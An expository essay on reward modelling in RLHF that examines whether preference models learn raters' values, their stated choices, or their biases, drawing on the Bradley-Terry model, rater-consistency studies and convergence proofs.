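# Do preference models learn human values, or only what raters say?

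## How preference models are trained and what they could converge on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. A person, called a rater, compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the AI system to produce answers that score highly. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a rule for it. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

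RLHF is now only part of the process of turning a raw language model into an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last updated November 2026) places it between imitation of sample answers and reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Developers use preference models for tasks that have no such check.

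Raters can miss errors and favour answers that look thorough, and a preference model receives only their choices, not their reasons. As the data, the model and the number of training rounds grow, its scores might come closer to what raters value, or to their rating habits, including their mistakes.

### From ratings to a trained policy

InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, is still the standard example. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as raters. They first trained a language model to imitate answers that raters had written. Raters then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers per prompt. To build the preference model, the team removed the last layer of the imitation-trained model and made it output a single number instead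 of text.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, A wins 88% of the time. The score gap is the log-odds of A winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses. Only the gaps matter, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

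Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model's parameters until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. When many raters judge the same pair, the loss is smallest where the predicted share of wins equals the observed share. So if A won 73% of the comparisons, the best-fitting score gap is 1, regardless of why the raters picked A. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

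The last step trains the policy, meaning the AI system itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy should earn high scores without drifting far from the model it started as, and so training maximises

average score − (1/β) × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when they coincide. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy finds outputs that the preference model overrates. The number β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the harder training pushes towards high scores. (Many texts, Lambert's among them, put β in front of the penalty, so that a larger value there means a weaker push.)

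This problem has an exact solution, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from it. The ideal policy's probability for each output is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A score gap of g between two answers therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by e^(βg), so when β is large, even a small gap changes behaviour markedly.

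### Three things the scores could stand for

In the simplest case, as comparisons accumulate and its capacity grows, a preference model converges on the "population optimal" reward defined by Shapira and colleagues. This is the set of scores that would minimise the loss if the model could represent any scoring function and we knew, for every pair of answers, exactly what share of the rater population would choose each. If no set of scores can reproduce all the shares at once, the limit is a compromise among them. Further rounds of training complicate this, because each new policy gives raters new outputs to judge.

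By this definition, the limit describes raters' choices. Whether it also describes their values depends on what those choices express, which could be any of three things. A stated preference is what a rater says or clicks when asked. A considered preference is what the same rater would choose with full information, time and attention. Underlying values, if they exist, are whatever makes an outcome good by the person's own standards.

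Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, draws finer distinctions among the possible targets for an AI system: instructions, intentions, preferences revealed in behaviour, informed preferences, interests and values. Informed preferences are what a person would want if rational and informed, which is close to considered preferences as defined here. He warns that to reach them, a designer has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, so the exercise is no longer purely empirical. The designer cannot get that filter from the ratings alone.

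The people who build these systems have often claimed only to capture what particular people say they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and not to broader human values. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, treat the preference model as an optimisation target rather than an accurate picture of human values. They also list the method's assumptions, beginning with the assumptions that preferences exist and that all of them can be measured.

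### Random and systematic error

A simple model of rating makes the difference between these targets concrete. Suppose that a rater forms an impression of each answer and picks the one with the higher impression, where

impression = true reward + systematic error + random error.

The true reward, R*, represents the underlying values. Systematic error pushes ratings in the same direction repeatedly, as when raters favor an answer for its length. Random error has no consistent direction, as when a rater misclicks or loses focus.

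The Bradley-Terry model accounts for random rater error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that one can read the formula as a description of how a noisy rater produces answers. If the random errors have the distribution that the formula assumes, the fitted score gap converges on the gap in true reward plus the gap in systematic error. Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many labels make the estimate of this sum ten times more precise, but they don't reduce the systematic error in it.

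Some versions of the formula include a "rationality" parameter, which sets how closely choices follow the scores. Lowering it treats systematic error as extra noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a single fixed value is inadequate for real feedback, where biases are structured and depend on context. The arithmetic supports this, because a bias can push a share across 50%, while extra noise only moves predicted shares towards 50%.

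Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use invented numbers to work through a case in which 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain style of answer. For an evenly matched pair, the share of labels favoring that style rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted score gap rises from 0 to about 0.12. Nobody has yet measured whether strain affects preference ratings this way, and the paper presents this effect as a hypothesis to test. The calculation holds for a bias of that size from any cause.

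Their paper also distinguishes bias from correlated errors, which may arise when raters work for one vendor under the same conditions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift but makes it harder to measure.

### A worked example

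Take a factual question with two candidate answers. One is short and correct. The other is long and fluent, and contains a mistake. Suppose that 25% of raters notice the mistake, and that all of them choose the correct answer. The remaining 75% go by appearance, and only 30% of them choose the short one. The correct answer then wins

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.475,

or 47.5% of comparisons. The score gap that fits this share is the logarithm of 0.475/0.525, about −0.10, with the wrong answer on top. More labels have the following effect.

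| Labels on this pair | 95% range for the fitted gap | Chance that most labels favour the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.49 to +0.29 | about 27% |
| 1,000 | −0.22 to +0.02 | about 5% |
| 10,000 | −0.14 to −0.06 | below one in a million |
| 1,000,000 | −0.104 to −0.096 | practically zero |

With 100 labels, the sign of the fitted gap is uncertain, so the correct answer has a fair chance of ranking higher by luck. Increasing the number of labels to a million makes the wrong ranking nearly certain, because the fitted gap is then about fifty standard errors below zero.

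The raters who saw the mistake unanimously chose the correct answer, which would require an infinite score gap. Suppose instead that a fully attentive rater would pick the correct answer 95% of the time, which makes the true gap 2.94. The systematic error is then −3.04, since the two must add up to the −0.10 in the data. A different pair of answers, with a true gap of −0.10 and no systematic error, would produce the same labels in the same proportions, so we can't distinguish the two cases by win count.

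Whether the ranking is right depends on how many raters notice the error. It is wrong if 25% notice but right if 30% do, because the correct answer then wins 51% of comparisons. The threshold is about 29%. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not change it, but giving raters more time or a reference source could raise the share who notice above it.

Both parts of the example are familiar to practitioners. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), common errors in preference data include longer answers looking more helpful and raters preferring fluent wrong answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that output length systematically confounds human preference judgments. The percentages in the example are made up, however, and how often real raters fall below such a tipping point has to be measured.

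### Three gaps that are easy to run together

When people say that a preference model "gets human preferences wrong", they may mean that it mispredicts its own labels. This kind of error is common in machine learning, and more data and larger models tend to reduce it. In the InstructGPT work, preference models predicted the choices of the raters whose labels they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out raters with 69.6%. Two training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Given that agreement rate, the highest accuracy any model could reach is between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if all the disagreement falls on pairs that are pure toss-ups, and 84% if raters are equally likely to disagree on every pair. So 72.4% could be almost at the maximum or more than ten points below it.

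Other measurements show preference models differing systematically from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested them on pairs designed to isolate such surface features. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features correlated positively with the trained models' preferences (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). Poor fitting may not be the only cause, since the paper also found the features unevenly distributed in the human choices.

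The gap between labels and considered preferences is the one in the worked example, and a preference model can have it while fitting its labels perfectly. Inattention is only one source. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and might misread what the user wanted. They also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". A rater who followed the training instructions faithfully could thus record a choice that neither the rater nor the researchers would endorse on reflection. (All this supposes that the rater has a settled preference to report, which is not always so.)

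Accuracy scores do not measure this gap, and a model that has it can even score higher. In the example, a model that ranks the long wrong answer first matches 52.5% of the labels, compared with 47.5% for a model with the right ranking. Something similar may happen in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of weakening the link between length and score also lowered accuracy at predicting preferences. That result is ambiguous, because some raters will have wanted the longer answer for good reasons.

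The gap between considered preferences and values raises a philosophical problem before any statistical one. Gabriel, following Hume, observes that people can be fully informed and reason soundly yet still want things that harm themselves or others. He also takes up Amartya Sen's point that people who have had little learn to want little, so their preferences may understate what they deserve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises a similar concern about preferences inferred from clicks, which may be misinformed, harmful or adapted to circumstance.

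Two further papers attribute the gap to how preferences form. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) treats values as what people really care about, and preferences as dependent on their current understanding of the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about values but aren't the proper target for alignment. On that view, even a flawless model of considered preferences would be evidence about what people value, which someone would still have to interpret. No error rate exists for this gap because researchers have no agreed measure of values to check a preference model against.

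## Whether raters have settled values to report

The rating model in the previous section assumes that every answer has a true reward, R*, before anyone asks about it, and that a rating is R* plus errors. Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether people have such values ready to report. Psychologists and survey researchers have tested this by asking the same people the same question twice.

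### What "true preferences" could mean

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on observed choices alone, an approach he later called revealed preference. It requires choices to be consistent, so a shopper who buys A when B is also affordable should not buy B on another day when A is affordable. If choices obey rules of this kind, an economist can describe them with a ranking of the options, without making claims about the shopper's mind. On this view, a preference model that predicted every choice would have learned all there is to learn. But the view also implies that no choice can be a mistake, so the raters in the worked example who picked the fluent wrong answer would simply have preferred it. And if someone's choices break the rule, there is no ranking for a model to learn.

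In 1977, John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences to allow for mistakes. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or passing emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. These are close to considered preferences. Harsanyi wanted social policy to serve true preferences, excluding antisocial ones such as sadism and envy.

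Philosophers turned the same idea into a theory of what is good for a person. On informed-desire accounts, something is good for you if you would want it once you were fully informed. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, something is good for you if your fully informed self would want your actual self to want it. Railton made this change because the two selves have different needs. For example, your fully informed self would know every road and have no use for a map, but would want your actual self to want one if you didn't know the way.

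David Velleman objected in 1988 that "what you would want if you knew the facts" may have several answers. The same facts can be presented as a table, a story or a film, each form moves people differently, and none is neutral. David Sobel (1994) argued that no one person can sample certain lives together. Part of living as a traditional Amish person, for example, is never having lived otherwise, so nobody can hold that experience in mind alongside other lives and compare them. Connie Rosati (1995) added that a person who managed it would have changed so much that their original self might have no reason to accept the changed self's verdict.

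These objections concern whole lives, but most ratings are about narrower questions. A rater deciding which answer gives the right tax deadline needs one fact, and it hardly matters how they learn it. Informed preference is a workable target for such ratings, but it becomes less workable as requests get closer to advice on whether to leave a marriage or a religion.

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a broader criticism of behavioural economists who try to remove the effects of mistakes from people's choices. They argued that this procedure assumes an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them, and that no psychological theory explains where those preferences would come from. A standard example is a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even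 with perfect information, memory and self-control, the customer may still find whatever is at the front more tempting. There would then be no false belief or reasoning error to correct, so nothing would determine which choice was the true one.

This criticism applies to the formula "true reward + systematic error". If it is right, then for some pairs of answers the analyst, not the rater, decides what counts as true reward and what counts as error. The criticism doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes, though. A rater who overlooked a wrong date will usually admit the mistake on seeing the right one, so "error" has a clear meaning in such cases.

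A milder possibility is that people's values are real but unfinished. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) note that the standard arguments for maximising expected utility assume settled values, and they model someone who thinks harder about the options before choosing. Suppose an option seems worth 5, but on reflection covers two equally likely versions, worth 3 and 7. Someone who sees the difference can pick the better version and get 7, while choosing without reflection would bring 5 on average. London and Mohseni prove that under broad conditions such reflection has strictly positive expected value.

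London and Mohseni's proof requires that people cannot predict which way reflection will move their valuation of an option, so their current valuation must equal the average of the valuations they might reach. They treat this as a condition of rationality, but it also helps identify systematic error in ratings. If nobody can predict how reflection would change a rater's snap judgments, those judgments are right on average by the rater's own standards, and collecting more of them helps. The error is systematic when an outsider can predict the direction of the change, as when pointing out a mistake reliably moves raters towards the shorter answer.

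### What developers consult raters for

How much it matters whether raters have settled values depends on why a developer consults them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, and the designers may overrule them freely. Under evidence, raters provide information about facts, such as whether a dosage is right, or about the community's views, such as whether people would find something offensive. Under authority, raters have standing to decide, much as a legislature does, and can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

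The roles imply different standards of error.

| Role of raters | What a correct rating matches | What counts as systematic error | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgment | A shared departure from that judgment | Noise |
| Evidence of a fact | The fact | A shared mistake about the fact | Some raters are wrong |
| Evidence of community views | The spread of views in the community | A skewed sample of people | Information about the spread |
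| Authority | Nothing outside the decision | A flaw in the procedure | A dispute for the voting rule to settle |

Coyne reads the InstructGPT work as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about hard cases, and marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On that reading, a preference model is correct when it reproduces the researchers' opinions, and the raters' own values don't matter. Coyne classes a 2022 Anthropic project as evidence instead. Its raters mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the company did not select them for agreement.

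The question changes most when raters have the authority to decide the answer. If a panel has the authority to decide whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, its ratings settle the matter, and a preference model that reproduced them exactly would have nothing further to learn about it. Coyne argues that the panel has this authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the population, its decisions stay within reasonable readings of the question, and the designers consent to its authority. A lone contractor has no such authority, and a hiring test for agreement with the designers, like the one used for InstructGPT, removes the independence that the role requires.

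Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role to suit the question: evidence of fact for medical dosages, evidence of community views for offensiveness, authority for political controversy, and mainly extension for tone. The worked example calls for evidence because it contains a factual mistake, and a majority of raters can be plainly wrong about a fact. Many instructions don't specify the role. A rater told to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whose standard to apply, and Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement among raters. Some disagreement may be worth keeping anyway. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that legitimate variation has value in itself as an expression of pluralism.

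Raters could still serve as authorities even if they make up their minds on the spot, just as a legislature can begin a debate without settled views. But if the wording of a question changes their answers, some of that authority passes to whoever wrote the question.

### Unstable answers in surveys and gambles

The political scientist Philip Converse published the classic evidence that people's answers are unstable in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and many people's answers changed from one interview to the next. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the 1956 answers would have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded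 that some people held firm opinions on the question and the others answered more or less at random. Researchers call such random answers non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen re-examined the same interviews in 1975 and blamed the questions instead. After allowing for random error from vague wording, he estimated that the underlying opinions were much more stable. So people can give unstable answers either because they have no opinion or because the question measures their opinion poorly.

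Psychologists found that stated preferences can also shift systematically with how a question is asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles with nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. When asked to choose, people often took the safe gamble, but when asked to name a selling price for each, many put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe gamble. The opposite reversal was much less common, whereas random errors would have produced both at similar rates. The usual explanation is that people attend more to the odds when they choose and more to the amounts when they set a price.

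In RLHF, raters may compare two answers or score each one separately. If the two formats lead raters to order answers differently, a preference model trained on comparisons will learn a different ordering from one trained on ratings. Collecting more data in either format won't show which ordering to trust.

A study of conversations with chatbots gives weak evidence of such a dependence. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people about how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then had them talk to language models and rate the answers. Participants' survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation.

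### Similar items, different scores

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) directly challenge the assumption that raters have settled preferences. They sort ratings into four kinds. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact results from a failure of the task, such as a misread scale. A genuine preference expresses the rater's values or tastes, even if these are still loosely formed. Ghafouri and colleagues expect genuine preferences to stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

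Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this steadiness in two datasets. In Kirk and colleagues' PRISM, people scored each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In *PluriHarms*, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more.

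| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs 15 or more points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the model offers to help. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as artefacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed-preference cases, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader can see that reply as balanced or evasive.

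The PluriHarms data contain no exact repeats, so the researchers used seven pairs of similar prompts to test the effect of wording. They judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. For these three, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

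They also measured how much each rater's scores varied within themes such as privacy or child harm. The steadier half of the raters scored prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers could not screen for it in advance. The paper's most striking figure is that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that much of current RLHF treats noise as signal. (A very similar abstract on the conference's website, *Position*, subtitled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, makes the milder claim that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination".)

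### How far the figures support the conclusion

The 19.9% includes many pairs that are not repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 share a prompt, but only 65 also share the text of the answer. Kirk and colleagues showed people answers from up to four models to an opening prompt so that they could score the answers differently. A gap in scores between two different answers to the same prompt may be a legitimate preference.

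The figure is also hard to reconcile with others in the paper. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives 54.9%, based on 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The average difference of 23.7 points fits the higher rate better. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, whereas the 44 identical cases differ by 35.

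Those 44 cases may not all show people changing their minds, although they look like the cleanest evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings on separate occasions, but some may come from a single turn. After the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM participants rated two answers sampled from the same model, and two such samples can be identical, especially for greetings and thanks. A score of exactly 50 also appears in four of the nine cases that the paper describes, possibly because people sometimes left a slider in the middle.

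Even at face value, the 44 cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, a limitation they acknowledge. Only 4 of the 44 concern value-laden questions, while 26 are pleasantries or factual queries, so the cases are weak evidence about contested value judgments, the paper's main concern.

The 35.7% for PluriHarms has a similar problem. Of its 673 observations, 392 come from four pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to score differently, such as a question about how a school records grades and a broader one about pupils' personal details. Only the other three pairs test wording, and a single researcher judged the two versions in each to be equivalent. One of these pairs is about finding weaknesses in an app, and only one version rules out exploiting them. Yet in another pair, about self-injury, the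 researchers treat a similar assurance as a real difference.

How consistent raters appear also depends on where their scores fall on the scale. In the steadiest of the three pairs, 89% of raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other. That pair is about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and both versions average 6.2 out of 100, so close to zero that scores have little room to differ. In the other two pairs, whose scores lie further from the end of the scale, 63% and 58% of raters stayed within 15 points.

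The 18.6% does not rest on repeated ratings at all. The measure behind it compares the spread of a rater's scores within a theme with the spread across random sets of that rater's prompts. Li and colleagues generated prompts that range from harmless to plainly dangerous, so a rater who tells them apart will show a wide spread within a theme. A rater who scores everything about child harm near 100 will look consistent. This could by itself explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher scores. (By the same measure, most raters varied less within themes than across random sets, so their scores had some structure.)

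The number is also uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) change if only the steadier half of the raters count. Another 11 change if only the less steady half count, for a total of 28 (18.7%). Li and colleagues also designed the set so that 64% of prompts would come from the middle of the harm range, where a small shift in scores can flip a majority. Ordinary rating data with more clear-cut cases should show fewer flips.

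In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, but with so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, and the researchers left them out of later tests. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the effect of wording more broadly than a test with seven pairs of prompts. Ten raters judged 650 items under reworded instructions. Their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the wording changed it by 0.07. This effect is modest, but it concerns the wording of the instructions, not of the material that people judge.

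Even if raters' judgments were stable, they could still be wrong. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were, which is more a matter of perception than preference. When they repeated the task, their judgments were highly stable, even with the order of the responses reversed. But different people's judgments of overall similarity agreed only weakly, at 0.37 on a similar scale, so each person may have been applying a steady standard of their own. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, and the same is true of a rater who is consistently misled by fluent wrong answers.

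### Whether a noise model can absorb the instability

Some researchers would accept the instability but deny that it is a problem. In random-utility models, which include Bradley-Terry, a person's choices vary from moment to moment around a stable score. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree about constructed preferences, but object that such models do not separate these from non-attitudes, which have no preference behind them, or from systematic effects of wording and order, which a preference model should not learn.

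Leaving ties aside, the 68% agreement in the three-day retest has at least two possible explanations that are hard to tell apart. Raters may lean towards one response in every pair and pick it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Or they may have a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). A third session would not help, since both explanations predict three matching choices on 52% of pairs. For four sessions the predictions are 41% and 44%, and it would take thousands of pairs to distinguish them reliably.

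For the fitted scores, the distinction may matter less than Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. If raters choose at random between two answers, each answer's share of wins tends to 50% and the score gap tends to zero, which correctly represents the absence of a preference. Such non-attitudes waste ratings but don't favour either answer. Pooled preferences can also be very stable when individuals' preferences are not. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not. But this test cannot detect effects of format or wording that raters share, because those effects would be present in both halves.

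A more ambitious reply is to give the noise model extra parameters for each rater and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that such a model could accommodate the inconsistencies they found. But they argue that developers should treat the kinds of rating differently, by excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where raters construct preferences, and repairing the task where it produces artefacts. They add that the inconsistency tends towards leniency about harm, which symmetric noise would not produce. That claim depends on the within-theme measure, so it has the same weakness. Their argument for different treatment is stronger, because a model that estimates the effect of wording still doesn't determine which wording to trust.

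They concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting ratings by consistency makes preference models better. They estimate that collecting the data to find out, by showing raters 5% of the items a second time, would add $250 to a $5,000 job.

### Raters under strain

Preferences might also depend on a rater's state, as in the earlier example of strained raters from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, each state s, such as calm or distress, has its own probability p_s that the rater prefers one answer to another. The data show only the average of p_s over the states that raters were in, so lasting strain that pushes choices in one direction acts as a systematic error.

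Preference work itself could strain raters when prompts concern abuse or self-harm, or they could carry strain over from other jobs for the same vendor, such as labelling violent content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under this strain come to favour answers that validate feelings immediately and without reservation. They make five predictions. The preference should grow with a rater's exposure to such material. Models trained on the resulting labels should show this style strongly in conversations about distress and hardly at all in neutral ones. Models with different rater pools should differ most on distressing topics. The affected models should also offer more validation relative to practical help, and respond to borderline safety prompts with support more often than with stock refusals.

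The hypothesis again raises the problem of the inner rational agent. Harsanyi's definition favours the calm rater's choice, but a distressed rater may know better what comforts a distressed user. We cannot tell from the ratings alone whose judgment to prefer.

The hypothesis is still untested. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and testing the exposure prediction would require companies' private records of what each rater saw and when. The planned pilot compares three training stages of one open model, Tülu 3. It could show that the style is measurable and changes with training, but not that strain among raters caused it.

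## What a preference model converges on as comparisons accumulate

Suppose that raters have settled values, so that every answer has a true reward, and that developers can collect unlimited comparisons. Whether the fitted scores then approach the true reward depends on how raters turn their values into choices. Theorists have worked out what a preference model learns if raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, which is a favourable case, and what it learns if raters pay uneven attention, differ from one another or see only part of what they judge.

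### If the Bradley-Terry model is true

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, developers with unlimited comparisons would know how often each option beats any other, and could calculate the difference between their scores from that. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the resulting theorem that raters' choice probabilities determine the true scores up to an additive constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

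Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved how fast a preference model's error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer, as when developers freeze a language model and train only a new last layer. With n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(d/n).

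This guarantee covers only differences between answers that are linked by a chain of comparisons. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never an answer from one pair with an answer from the other, the data don't determine whether C and D are better or worse than A and B.

Thin coverage also causes trouble when developers train a policy on the scores. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which a policy that always picks the highest fitted score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developers collect. The fit can overrate an answer that appears in few comparisons, and a policy that picks the highest score will favor overrated answers. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to score each answer at the low end of its margin of error. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.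 Zhu and colleagues see InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model as a rough version of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near outputs that the data cover.

Comparisons have a further advantage in tasks with many steps, such as steering a robot. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested them against demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward most with five pieces of each kind of feedback, but comparisons did so when feedback was unlimited. Even unlimited feedback from a single environment left some of the reward undetermined.

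### The closest fit if the model is false

Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model whether or not it is true. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, as comparisons accumulate, the fitted scores converge on those that best predict how often raters prefer one item in a pair to the other. These scores minimize the KL divergence between the actual and predicted rates, averaged over pairs and weighted by how often raters compared each pair. If no scores can match every rate, the choice of which pairs to show raters therefore affects the result.

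Pukdee and colleagues also show that scores can match every share if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come independently from two separate distributions. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how much more common it is among winners than among losers. Developers can produce such data without raters, for instance by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. The formula would fit perfectly, but the scores would measure only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given answer. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the scores track anyone's values.

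### Raters with uneven attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models raters for whom examining an answer takes effort. For each pair of answers,

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + a × (R*(A) − R*(B)).

The true reward R* is here a rater's considered preference, the judgment they would reach after taking in everything relevant. The default covers whatever sways the choice regardless of merit, such as the order or format of the answers. The attention multiplier a, which cannot be negative, describes how much the true difference in reward between the answers affects the choice. If a is zero, raters miss that difference and their choices carry no information about it. The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the difficulty of finding out more, and a is the inverse of that difficulty.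 Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula for raters and does not claim to derive it from first principles.

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in 52.5% of comparisons, which makes the log-odds 0.10. The answers could differ in quality by only 0.1, with raters seeing the difference clearly (a = 1), or they could differ by 5, with hardly anyone noticing (a = 0.02). Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley-Terry model treats both as near ties. The hidden case matters more for safety because it includes fluent answers with subtle flaws.

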